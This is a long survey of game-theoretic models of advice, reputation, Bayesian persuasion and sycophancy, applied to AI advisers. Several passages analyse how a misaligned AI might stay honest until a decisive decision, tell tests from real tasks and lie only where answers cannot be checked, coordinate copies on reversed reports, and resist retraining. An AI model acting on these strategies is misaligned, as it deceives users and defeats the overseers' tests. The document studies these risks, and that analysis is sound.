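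In theory, if the listener has no other information, an unbiased adviser reports honestly and the listener always follows the advice. Kamijo and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium under some natural conditions. This no longer holds when the listener has good enough private information. In their experiment, people without private information followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They followed it less often after the adviser changed its recommendation or repeated the same one for many rounds. Both effects were weaker when the adviser was an automated agent.

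### How far a long future can replace commitment

In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) model an adviser who expects to give advice indefinitely. They describe a construction firm that proposes one project to each of a series of mayors. A third of the projects are good, and only the firm knows which. A mayor gets 1 from accepting a good project and −1 from accepting a bad one, while the firm gets 1 whenever a mayor accepts. If there were only one project, the mayor would ignore the firm's advice and reject the project.

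Suppose each mayor can see the firm's whole record and will ignore the firm if it has ever lied. An honest firm earns an average of 1/3 per term. If it recommends a bad project, it gains 1 now but loses all its later earnings. If a payoff next term is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, those later earnings are worth δ/(3(1 − δ)). This is more than 1 when δ is above 3/4, so a patient enough firm tells the truth.

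The firm would prefer to be partly honest. If it could commit to recommending every good project and half the bad ones, a recommendation would be right half the time, which is just enough for the mayor to accept. The firm would earn 2/3 per term and the mayors would get nothing on average.

In this example, concern for its reputation can replace a firm's commitment to honesty, but not a commitment to lie about a fixed share of bad projects. To lie about only some of them, the firm must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so what it gains now from each lie must exactly equal the future earnings it loses by being trusted less. If the firm happens never to lie, it earns no more than an honest firm would. Since it was indifferent each time, it can't expect to earn more than this when it does lie.

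Better ways of checking the firm's conduct could make the mayors worse off. Best and Quigley describe a device called a "Coin and Cup". The firm tosses a coin that only it can see, recommends a bad project if the coin shows heads, and reveals the coin after the mayor has decided. Later mayors can check that the firm kept to its rule, so they have no reason to punish it, and a patient firm earns the full 2/3. An AI developer might be able to do the same by later publishing the random numbers behind each answer.

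Having many listeners at once has a similar effect. If a firm advises 300 mayors and about 100 projects are good, the mayors can check afterwards that it recommended only about 200. As the number of listeners grows, they become less likely to punish the firm by mistake. An AI with millions of users might keep their trust this way while misleading a predictable share of them.

Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, reach a less reassuring result by assuming that the adviser might be a type that always follows a fixed rule. Suppose the mayors think the firm might always recommend good projects and also 40% of bad ones. A strategic firm can imitate that rule, and if it is patient enough, it is guaranteed nearly 0.6 per term in every equilibrium. The mayors therefore average at most about 0.07, compared with 1/3 from honest advice.

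They also work out how the firm behaves along the way, in the equilibrium that is best for it. When its reputation for following the rule is high enough (at least 5/6 in this example), it lies about every bad project and the mayor still accepts. At lower levels it randomises between lying and telling the truth, and usually lies more as its reputation improves. A good record can therefore signal that a lie is coming, as in Sobel's model.

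All of this relies on the listener's threat to stop listening, which may not be believable. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, give the example of a parent who warns a child that one lie will end all trust. After the child lies, both would be better off if the parent kept listening, so both have reason to drop the threat. A child who expects the threat to be dropped won't be afraid to lie.

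Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for equilibria in which the two sides would never both prefer to drop a punishment and return to another part of the same arrangement. Under fairly weak conditions, no such equilibrium gives the listener a payoff close to the best that repeated play could otherwise support, so the listener has to compromise. In the budget example, the AI might report the right budget θ truthfully and the listener might set a figure between θ and the AI's ideal of θ + b.

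This can still be much better than a single round of cheap talk. With b at 0.12, a budget of θ + 0.05 would give the listener an average loss of 0.0025, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium of the one-shot game. The AI's average loss would fall from 0.050 to about 0.005. If the AI lies, the punishment is that it goes back to telling the truth while the listener sets low budgets when θ is high, which hurts the AI more than the listener. Silence can't serve as the punishment.

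Renegotiation matters most with an AI that is biased but still useful, because the listener would have a reason to keep using it even after catching it lying. The problem doesn't arise if the AI's interests are directly opposed to the listener's, because the listener then loses nothing by ignoring it.

### What an AI's reputation attaches to

These models assume that the adviser who lied is the one who loses credibility, and that it cares about the loss, but neither assumption is certain to hold for an AI.

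Copies of one model have the same weights, so if the model is misaligned, all of its copies probably are, although different instructions could make them behave differently. A lie to one user would therefore be evidence that other users' copies are misaligned too. But this helps only if users share their records. Otherwise, a hostile AI could lie to each of them in turn, and each would find out separately.

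Copies can also give a lot of advice before anyone sees the results of the first advice. The ratio R should compare the decisions made after a lie is exposed with those made before. Suppose an AI gives advice at a steady rate for three years, and it takes two years to see whether a policy works. Two years of decisions then come before the first lie is exposed and one year comes after, so R is about 1/2. In the two-policy example, this is too low to deter lies about bad policies, whether the AI is hostile or wants every policy adopted.

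Developers often replace models faster than that. A successor may not share the old model's aims, so the old model's record is weaker evidence about it. Suppose people would give a completely new model an α of 0.6 and think there is an even chance that the successor has inherited the old model's aims. The successor then starts at about 0.78 if the old model had earned an α of 0.95, and at 0.3 if people had caught the old model lying. So even an AI that cared about its successor's influence would gain less from honesty than if it stayed in use itself.

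The developer usually outlasts its models and has its own reputation to protect. This gives the developer a reason to train honest models and test them, but it doesn't give a misaligned model a reason to be honest. The developer may not know the model's aims any better than its customers do.

It is also unclear whether we should want an AI to value its future influence. A misaligned AI that didn't would lie whenever lying helped it now, and would probably reveal itself early. One that did might be honest for a long time and then lie about something important. An aligned AI that cared only about the current decision would have no reason to distort its advice, while Morris's good adviser lies because it cares about later decisions. So making an AI care more about its future influence could make some misaligned systems more honest on ordinary questions but make an aligned system less candid.

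Threatening to retrain a model caught lying might be more believable than threatening to ignore it, because the developer can keep using a retrained model and so gives up much less. The threat would deter only an AI that wanted to keep its current aims, and such an AI would also have a reason to hide them.

Reputation gives the least protection when one decision outweighs all later ones. If an AI could gain lasting control of something important through a single piece of advice, it would no longer need anyone to believe it afterwards, and R would be close to 0. An aligned AI would also have no reputational reason to distort its answer, so it would tell the truth. The official would then face the same problem as in a single round of advice. If a misaligned AI had been waiting for this decision, its earlier honest answers would not have revealed that it was misaligned.

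## Whether honesty survives when answers are never checked

A lie damages an adviser's reputation only if somebody discovers it, and for many questions nobody ever will. A person might ask an AI whether insects feel pain, or whether people living a thousand years from now matter as much as people alive today, and no later event will settle either question.

In the earlier example, an official decides on two policies, the second R times as important as the first, with advice from an AI that is friendly with probability 0.8 and otherwise hostile. When the official could check the first answer before deciding on the second policy, a hostile AI told the truth about the first whenever R was above 2. If the results never come out, this incentive disappears. Each policy is equally likely to be good or bad, so a hostile AI that always lies says "good" half the time, as does a friendly AI that never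 lies. Hearing either answer therefore leaves α, the official's probability that the AI is friendly, at 0.8. The hostile AI can lie about both policies without losing any trust, however large R is.

If the listener already leans one way, a message can change their opinion of the adviser, but only by agreeing or disagreeing with them. Suppose a listener thinks the answer to a question is 70% likely to be "yes". The adviser is equally likely to be an expert, who always knows the answer, or an ordinary adviser, whose evidence is right 75% of the time. Both report honestly for now, and the listener will then decide how far to rely on the same adviser for a second question. An expert says "yes" 70% of the time. An ordinary adviser says it 60% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. Bayes' rule gives these results:

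| What the listener finds out | Probability that the adviser is an expert |
|---|---|
| Only that the adviser said "yes" | 0.54 |
| Only that the adviser said "no" | 0.43 |
| That the adviser was right | 0.57 |
| That the adviser was wrong | 0 |

Without outcome observation, a true "no" costs the adviser as much trust as a false one.

The same thing happens to α. If the official thinks a policy is 70% likely to be good and expects a hostile AI always to lie, hearing "good" raises α from 0.8 to 0.90 and hearing "bad" lowers it to 0.63, whether or not the answer is true. A hostile AI that will advise on a bigger decision later therefore has a reason to agree with the official more often than it otherwise would.

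### Telling listeners what they already think

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) uses this kind of updating to explain slanted news. In its model, experts always report honestly, while ordinary advisers say whatever will make them look most like experts.

In the example above, an ordinary adviser would look better after saying "yes". It can't say "yes" every time, though, because then only an expert would ever say "no", and "no" would become the better answer for its reputation. In equilibrium it must say "yes" exactly as often as an expert does, which is 70% of the time. Its evidence points to "yes" only 60% of the time, so it reports a quarter of its "no" findings as "yes". In general, if the listener's prior for "yes" is θ and the evidence is right with probability π, the share of contrary findings it misreports is

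(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

If the listener's prior is 60% instead of 70%, this share falls from a quarter to a ninth. So the adviser misleads listeners with stronger opinions more often. When the true answer is "no", an ordinary adviser says "no" to a listener with a 70% prior only 56% of the time, compared with 75% if the adviser reported honestly.

The adviser gains nothing from slanting its answers. Both kinds of adviser now say "yes" equally often, so after either answer the listener still gives each kind a probability of one half. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that the slant can leave everyone worse off, even when listeners want only the truth and the adviser has no stake in what they believe.

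Gentzkow and Shapiro also prove that the slant shrinks as the listener becomes more likely to learn the truth, and disappears above some threshold. In the example, the threshold is about 61% if the adviser shares the listener's prior and values its reputation in proportion to the probability that it is an expert. The adviser can therefore be completely honest even if the listener often doesn't learn the truth. They expect little slant in weather forecasts and more in coverage of tax policy or a foreign war.

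Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that subordinates drift towards the boss's opinion because the firm needs to make workers put in effort. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating some number, and has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, she can reward the employee only for coming close to her estimate.

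The employee's report then depends on how much he knows about her view. If he knows nothing about it, his best guess at her estimate is his own honest estimate, so he reports that. If his evidence points to 40 and he knows that she thinks 60, he reports 60 and she learns nothing. If he has only an unreliable hint that she thinks 60, he reports a number between 40 and 60, and she can't fully undo the adjustment because she doesn't know what hint he had. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether, so that its workers have no reason to conform.

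This suggests that an AI is most likely to agree with users when their questions reveal their opinions. Leaving the opinion out should help, although the AI might still guess it from the wording.

### Whether this explains flattery by AI

Researchers call an AI's tendency to agree with its users *sycophancy*. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers above correct ones. This resembles the boss's problem, because a rater who can't check an answer can judge it only by what they already believe.

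*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models AI flattery as a reputation problem of this kind. A user compares answers from two chatbots. Only one has access to the information needed, and the user can't tell which. Each chatbot gains only if the user chooses it. The user never learns the correct answer but has a rough idea of it.

Suppose the answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the user's estimate is never off by more than 12.5, so the user can rule out any answer further from it than that. If the user tossed a coin whenever both answers were plausible, the uninformed chatbot would do best to give an answer between 25 and 75, because the user is least likely to rule those out. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as sycophancy.

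The user can remove this incentive by favouring the more extreme of two plausible answers. In one version of the rule, the probability of choosing the more extreme answer rises to about 92% if that answer is 0 or 100. The uninformed chatbot then has no reason to prefer the middle and guesses across the whole range, and the informed one does best by telling the truth. The user picks the informed chatbot about 89% of the time. Favouring the more extreme answer doesn't lower this chance, because when both answers are plausible, each is equally likely to come from the informed chatbot.

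The result depends on the user already knowing something. If the user's estimate could be off by 50, the success rate would fall to 67%. If the estimate were wrong by more than the user realised, the user might rule out the truth and reward a chatbot that made the same mistake. Hörner and Onuchic also find that an uninformed chatbot gives safer answers when it starts with the better reputation, or when correct answers are concentrated near the middle. The chatbots' only objective is to be chosen, so the model doesn't cover an AI whose objective is to influence what the user does.

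Other recent models take flattery as given. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) assume that a chatbot flatters at a fixed rate and study what happens to a user who reasons perfectly. In each round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot replies with a claim about one of two pieces of evidence. When it flatters, it picks the claim that most supports what the user just said. After 100 rounds with a chatbot that always flattered and could invent evidence, half of the simulated users had at some point become 99% sure of something false. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them didn't eliminate the problem either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects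 of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also treats flattery as a biased selection of evidence. Neither approach explains why the AI flatters, so neither can predict how much flattery would fall if users could check more of the answers.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides some evidence for the reputation explanation. In its experiment, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI, and those who got sycophantic answers trusted it more. But flattery may do less damage to decisions than these models imply. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings by an average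 of 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also gave them useful information. The effect was about as large for matters of preference as for questions with a correct answer. People also didn't want a more flattering version, which they rated as less useful and less enjoyable.

### Misled after endless messages

*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that when an adviser might be bad, a listener can't overcome these problems by asking for more reports, even if the listener hears infinitely many and reasons perfectly. Otherwise, if the adviser's evidence is noisy, a thousand reports should be much more informative than one.

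In the main example, the adviser receives a long series of findings about a yes-or-no question, each right 75% of the time, and sends a message after each one. A good adviser passes the findings on. A malevolent adviser, who wants the listener to get the answer wrong, reverses every one. Suppose 75% of the messages say "yes". Either the answer is "yes" and the adviser is good, or the answer is "no" and the adviser is malevolent. The listener can't tell which from further messages, because they keep arriving in the same proportion.

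If α is 0.8 and the listener starts with a belief of 0.5 in "yes", the first "yes" raises that belief to 0.65. More messages bring it close to 0.8 as the noise averages out, but it never goes higher, because the remaining doubt is about the adviser and the messages contain no information about that.

This is an *identification problem*, meaning that two different explanations predict exactly the same data. Cheng and Hsiaw work out when it arises by comparing how often each type of adviser says "yes" in the long run:

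| | If the answer is "yes" | If the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | 75% | 25% |
| Malevolent adviser, reversing every finding | 25% | 75% |
| Malevolent adviser, reversing four findings in five | 35% | 65% |
| Adviser who always wants the listener to believe "yes" | 75% | 75% |

The listener is certain to learn the answer in the long run only if no percentage appears in both the "yes" and "no" columns for the types of adviser the listener thinks possible. If the listener knew that a malevolent adviser reversed four findings in five, a long-run figure of 65% would reveal both the adviser's type and the answer. A malevolent adviser would therefore avoid that pattern and copy what a good adviser would say if the answer were different, a strategy Cheng and Hsiaw call *doublespeak*.

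In the last row, the adviser ignores its findings and says "yes" at random three times out of four, the same rate as a good adviser when the answer is "yes". With α at 0.8, a listener who hears 75% "yes" assigns "yes" a probability of 5/6, which matches the official's belief after a single "good" from an AI that knew whether the policy was good. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in an earlier version of *Bayesian Doublespeak*, prove more generally that endless noisy messages lead to the same outcomes as one message from an adviser who knows the answer.

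People who hear the same messages can also disagree permanently. Suppose a good adviser truthfully reports that the answer is "no", so only 25% of its messages say "yes". A listener who began 90% sure of "yes" and had an α of 0.8 would still be 69% sure of it. Someone who thought the adviser was probably malevolent would take the same messages as evidence for "yes". In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and Hsiaw note that when the adviser is likely enough to be bad, listeners can do worse on average than if they had ignored it.

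Letting listeners pay for a fact-check doesn't remove doublespeak in this model, since not everyone will pay. For a question like whether insects feel pain, no fact-check is available. Concern for reputation can remove doublespeak, but sometimes replaces it with babbling.

An AI can also fit a false report to data that the listener has already collected. The misaligned AI in Fudenberg and Liang's model got the wrong 60% of patients treated by making a false report that agreed with every figure the designer could check.

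### Learning from checkable questions

One remedy is to test the AI on questions with known answers and assume it is equally honest about the rest. How much this helps depends on how a misaligned AI would behave during the test.

Suppose an aligned AI always answers correctly, and a misaligned one lies on each question with probability q because it can't tell which answers people will check. After n correct answers in a row, Bayes' rule gives

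P(aligned | n correct answers) = α / (α + (1 − α)(1 − q)ⁿ)

If α starts at 0.8 and q is 0.1, twenty correct answers raise α to 0.97. But a misaligned AI that recognises the checkable questions will answer those honestly and lie on the others. Its record will be the same as an aligned AI's, so α will stay at 0.8 after any number of questions.

The listener may not know which of these descriptions fits. Let d be the probability that a misaligned AI can tell the questions apart. Then (1 − q)ⁿ in the formula becomes d + (1 − d)(1 − q)ⁿ, with these results:

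| d | α after 20 correct answers | Highest α that any record could produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When d is one half, twenty questions achieve nearly everything that testing can. If the AI is misaligned despite its record, the probability that it can tell the questions apart has risen from 50% to 89%, so the listener's concern should shift toward that ability.

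An AI is much easier to catch if it sometimes mistakes checkable questions for uncheckable ones. Suppose it does this with 1% of checkable questions and lies on those. A hundred correct answers then raise α to 0.92, and five hundred raise it to 0.998. The AI could avoid getting caught by lying only when it was very sure that nobody could check, but it would then tell the truth about more of the uncheckable questions too. Fudenberg and Liang describe a model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) in which the AI can't distinguish tests from real tasks and has imperfect memory. With enough tests, misaligned AIs in this model either slip up or behave well to avoid detection.

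Disguised tests seem harder to arrange for philosophical advice. A developer can make a test of an AI's accounting look like real accounting, but the AI can recognise that nobody can mark its answer to a question about the moral status of insects. The best substitutes may be questions that look impossible to mark but whose answers the tester knows, such as questions about unpublished experiments. These would show how the AI behaves when it thinks it is safe to lie, but not how it behaves on questions of ethics.

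A record on checkable questions would also be useful if honesty were a general trait. An AI that was truthful about chemistry would then be truthful about ethics, even if it knew that nobody could check. Training might produce such a trait, but the listener can't confirm this by checking more answers, because an AI without the trait could give the same ones.

Even an AI with no strategy may behave differently on the two kinds of question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports tests of eight language models in which a user insisted on a wrong answer. The models almost always held firm on well-established facts, but on puzzles they gave in more often when the user's claim took more steps to refute. Much of the increase came from the models' inability to check the claim themselves, so it isn't good evidence of dishonesty. Even so, a good record on easy facts overstates how well a model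 will resist pressure on harder questions.

### Scoring answers against other answers

A listener who can't check an answer can still compare it with other answers to the same question. Rewarding agreement would encourage everyone to say what they expect the others to say. *Peer prediction* methods try to avoid this by using each answer as evidence about what the others are likely to be. The best known is the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, explain it, an answer earns

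ln(share of respondents who gave it / average prediction of that share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. So an answer does well when it is more common than the respondents predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Suppose a large group must say whether insects feel pain. Everyone believes that the share of the group privately leaning towards "yes" is either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. Someone who leans towards "yes" treats their own opinion as evidence about the others. They conclude that 60% is three times as likely as 20%, and predict that half the group will say "yes". Someone who leans towards "no" thinks 20% is twice as likely as 60%, and predicts that a third will. If everyone is honest, the answers score as follows:

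| Answer | If 60% lean towards "yes" | If 20% lean towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| "No" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

A person who leans towards "yes" expects to score 0.11 by saying "yes" and −0.19 by saying "no". A person who leans towards "no" expects to score 0.05 by saying "no" and −0.28 by saying "yes". Both do best by answering honestly, even if nobody knows whether insects feel pain.

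Mytsyk and colleagues used this score to train a language model. They gave the model a question in which the user pressed a particular view, sampled a group of answers, and treated those answers as the respondents. Training on the score cut the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The training did not use the correct answers to the questions. Mytsyk and colleagues also cite Qiu and colleagues (2026), who train and evaluate models by how well one model's answers predict another's.

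The honest equilibrium may not explain the improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried related scoring methods, and some didn't reduce sycophancy even though they make honesty an equilibrium. They conjecture that the improvement comes from giving larger rewards for rarer answers. Their tests used true-or-false questions with known answers, so applying the result to uncheckable questions requires the same inference from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

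The truth serum also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone answers by tossing a coin and predicts an even split, every answer scores zero and nobody can gain by being honest. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a group can't raise its score for answers above the honest level by agreeing in advance on a common rule for answering. But it can do equally well by lying. If everyone in the insect example said the opposite of what they thought and adjusted their predictions to match, each person would get the same score as for honesty. The whole group would then be reversing its reports, as Cheng and Hsiaw's malevolent adviser does. Copies of one misaligned model might be able to coordinate on this reversal without communicating, since they would all reason in the same way.

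Honest human respondents would make this harder by fixing the meaning of the words. In the insect example, a single AI that leaned towards "yes" but said "no" to an honest group would lose 0.30 on average. It would still lie if it gained more than 0.30 from misleading the listener.

Even if every respondent is honest, they may all be wrong. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that their method draws out what the model believes, which may not be correct, and they cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026), who warn that polling models can amplify shared misconceptions. If 60% of the group leaned towards "yes" only because of an error in their common training data, every score in the table would be the same. Adding people to the group would help if they made different mistakes, but language models learned much of what they believe about ethics from human writing.

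## The case that commitment makes advice informative

A listener doesn't need to check an adviser's answers one by one if the adviser is bound to a known rule for turning facts into messages. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out which rule an adviser would choose if it had to commit before learning the facts.

### The prosecutor's rule

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. Only 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Under cheap talk, the prosecutor would call every defendant guilty and the judge would acquit them all.

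Suppose instead that the prosecutor chooses an investigation in advance and must report whatever it finds. An investigation that always found the truth would get him convictions in 30% of cases. He can do better with one that finds every guilty defendant guilty and also finds a fraction f of the innocent ones guilty. Out of 100 defendants, the finding "guilty" then covers 30 guilty people and 70f innocent ones:

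P(guilty | "guilty") = 30 / (30 + 70f)

The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2, so 70f can be as high as 30, and f as high as 3/7. At that rate she convicts 60 out of 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

No other rule gets more convictions. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty must, after the report, still average 0.3, the belief she started with. She convicts only when that belief is at least 0.5, so she can convict in at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases. To reach that limit, the prosecutor has to leave her belief at exactly 0.5 when she convicts and leave her certain of innocence when she acquits.

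The same calculation applies to the AI that wants every policy adopted. The official starts with a belief of 1/2 that a policy is good and needs a belief of 2/3 to adopt it, so the AI can get 3/4 of policies adopted by calling all of the good ones and half of the bad ones "good".

### What the judge gets out of it

| Rule | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No report, or cheap talk | 0 | 70 |
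| The prosecutor's best rule | 60 | 70 |
| Complete honesty | 30 | 100 |

The prosecutor's report is informative because it clears 40 innocent defendants with certainty. But the judge is right exactly as often as she would be without it, because she now convicts 30 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones she would have acquitted.

This result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how much it takes to convince the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain how to extend their method to listeners with information or preferences of their own, and such a judge can gain a lot. Suppose that after the report she also sees a clue that is right 60% of the time. If the report left her belief in guilt at 0.5, a clue pointing to innocence would make her acquit. The prosecutor does best to raise her belief to 0.6, so that she convicts even if the clue points to innocence. He can then accuse only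 50 people, of whom 30 are guilty, and she is right 80% of the time. The clue never changes a verdict, and without the report it would be too weak to help her.

Uncertainty about the judge's standards has a similar effect. If half of all judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 and half only when it is at least 0.75, and the prosecutor must use one rule for all of them, he aims for 0.75. The lenient judges are then right 90% of the time.

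Kamenica and Gentzkow also note that if the judge could commit to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, the prosecutor would have to reveal everything. Without that commitment, the judge would want to convict once the probability of guilt reached 0.5.

Making the two sides agree more can make the report less informative. If the judge were willing to convict at a 0.4 probability of guilt, the prosecutor could accuse 75 people instead of 60, including 45 of the 70 innocent ones.

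Commitment can also reduce what the listener learns. Suppose proof exists against every guilty defendant, and the prosecutor can hide it but not forge it. Without commitment, the judge is always right, because she can treat missing proof as a sign of innocence. If the prosecutor could commit to a vaguer investigation, he would go back to 60 convictions. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) predicts that commitment makes communication more informative when information can't be checked and less informative when it can, and finds that people in a laboratory mostly respond to commitment in the predicted directions.

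The prosecutor's rule also needs randomness, because it treats innocent defendants differently. If the law required the same report for the same facts, he would choose complete honesty, since 30 convictions are better than none. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2024) prove that, for almost all preferences and with finitely many states and actions, an adviser benefits from commitment exactly when it benefits from randomising. They add that varying the advice with irrelevant details can replace randomising. A school that wants to commit to a grading policy, for example, will want to give different grades to equally good students. An AI could likewise let the wording of a question decide which bad policies it praised, so a ban on random answers would achieve little unless it also covered answers that vary with irrelevant details.

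### When an adviser reveals everything, and when nothing

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to plot the adviser's expected payoff against the listener's belief. If the curve bends upwards (is convex), the adviser gains from spreading out the listener's beliefs and reveals everything. If it bends downwards (is concave), the adviser reveals nothing. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so the curve is neither convex nor concave, and he reveals part of the truth.

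Suppose the AI always wants a bigger budget, and the right figure is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 80. The budget averages 50 under any known reporting rule, so the AI's choice of rule affects only how much the budget varies. If the AI's payoff is the square root of the budget, it gets 7.07 from a certain budget of 50 and an average of 6.83 from revealing the right figure, so it reveals nothing. If its payoff is the square of the budget, it gets 2,500 from revealing nothing and an average of 3,100 from revealing the right figure, so it reveals the figure.

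An AI with a constant bias b would commit to complete honesty if it could, however large b is, because its average loss always equals the listener's average loss plus b². When b is 0.3, commitment reduces the listener's average loss from 0.083 to zero.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show where this stops with a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician. The best policy for the public is θ, and the lobbyist wants wθ + (1 − w)L, where L is some extreme policy and w is between 0 and 1. If m is the politician's estimate of θ after seeing the study, the lobbyist's payoff varies with the choice of study only through the average of

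(2w − 1)m²

This is convex if w is above 1/2, in which case the lobbyist funds a completely revealing study, and concave if w is below 1/2, in which case it funds none. L doesn't appear in the expression, so an adviser's willingness to commit to honesty depends on how strongly its wishes respond to the facts, not on how extreme they are.

### The most that a misaligned AI's best rule can help

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies how much a human can gain from an AI that commits to the rule that best serves its own aims. The state is a string of n bits. The human guesses every bit and gets 1 point for each correct guess. The AI knows the whole string and gets 1 point for each bit the human guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is right. For example, the bits could represent n software components, each safe (1) or unsafe (0), and the AI could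 want the human to judge as many as possible safe.

Let R₀ be the average number of correct guesses the human would make without advice. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any rule that is best for the AI, the human averages at most

(n + R₀) / 2

This is halfway between R₀ and a perfect score, so the AI's advice can remove at most half of the human's mistakes. The human already gets at least half of the bits right by guessing the more likely value of each, so the human's score can rise by a factor of at most 3/2.

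For the proof, suppose no bit is more likely to be 1 than 0, and let P be the average number of 1s in the string. Without advice, the human guesses 0 for every bit, so R₀ = n − P.

1. For each bit, count 1 if the human's guess is right and another 1 if the guess is "1". The total is at most 1 when the bit is 0 and at most 2 when it is 1. So the human's score and the AI's score add up to at most n + P on average.
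2. The AI can always use the following rule. It draws a second string at random from the same distribution and tells the human that the truth is one of the two, without saying which. Each is equally likely, so the human can guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. If a bit is 1 with probability p, this happens with probability 2p − p², which is at least 1.5p when p is at most 1/2. So the AI can get at least 1.5P.
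3. The AI's best rule must give it at least that much, which leaves at most n + P − 1.5P = n − P/2 for the human. This equals (n + R₀)/2.

The argument for bits that are more likely to be 1 is similar.

If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing, because the AI can use the prosecutor's rule on each bit separately. The human gains only when the bits are related in ways that prevent this, because persuading the human about one bit then also reveals something about others. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the gain is small if the bits are nearly independent. If every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence, the human gains at most ηn correct guesses. With 100 bits and η = 0.05, that is at most five correct guesses.

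They also give a six-bit example in which the human's score can rise from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26, so the best possible constant lies between 39/31 and 3/2. But the human gains in this example only if the AI breaks a tie in the human's favor. Five of the six bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so if the AI says nothing, the human can guess 1 for all five without lowering their expected score. Silence then gives the AI a score of 5, the same as the rule that helps the human. These figures are limits on what the human could gain from a misaligned AI, and the human may gain nothing.

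### Rules that bind only some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) considers an adviser who announces a rule that binds only with probability x. Otherwise the adviser sees the state and sends whatever message it likes. The listener can't tell whether the rule was binding.

If the rule doesn't bind, the prosecutor always says "guilty". He can offset this by promising a more honest investigation. The overall share of innocent defendants he accuses must still be at most 3/7:

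(1 − x) + xf = 3/7

At x = 0.8, the prosecutor promises to accuse 2/7 of innocent defendants and still gets 60% of defendants convicted. At x = 4/7, he has to promise complete honesty. Below 4/7, even that promise doesn't convince the judge, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero.

The judge gains nothing at any value of x, but some listeners do better when the adviser's commitment is weaker. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a country's leader who wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank for a report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, 0 if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad, and 1 otherwise.

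- If the report always binds, the leader chooses one that is right 75% of the time. The firm invests 2 or 1 with equal probability and makes an average profit of 1/4, the same as without a report.
- If the report binds with probability 2/3, the leader asks for a completely accurate one, because the firm would otherwise not trust good news enough. The firm invests 2 after good news and nothing after bad news, and its profit rises to 1/3.
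- If the probability is any lower, no report can justify a large investment. The firm makes the small investment and its profit falls back to 1/4.

Commitment that binds only occasionally can also help when the adviser has a constant bias. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a proof that, in the standard budget example, any positive probability of commitment makes both sides better off than pure cheap talk.

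Dworczak and Smolin point out that their model of trust within limits is equivalent to one in which a hostile adviser has committed to telling the truth with probability α.

### When only the totals are visible

A listener may not see the rule an adviser uses to choose messages but may see how often the adviser sends each one, as when a university publishes its grade distribution. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a rule credible if the adviser can't gain by secretly switching to another rule that sends each message as often as the original does.

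Their first example is a used-car seller. As in the courtroom, 30% of cars are good and a buyer needs to be at least 50% sure, so the seller wants to pass every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones. Buyers can see that 60% of cars pass. But the seller gets 2 from any sale, and values an unsold good car at 1 and an unsold bad one at 0. The seller would therefore rather pass bad cars and keep the good ones, and can do this while still passing 60% of cars. Buyers expect this, so the seller can't credibly give them any useful information.

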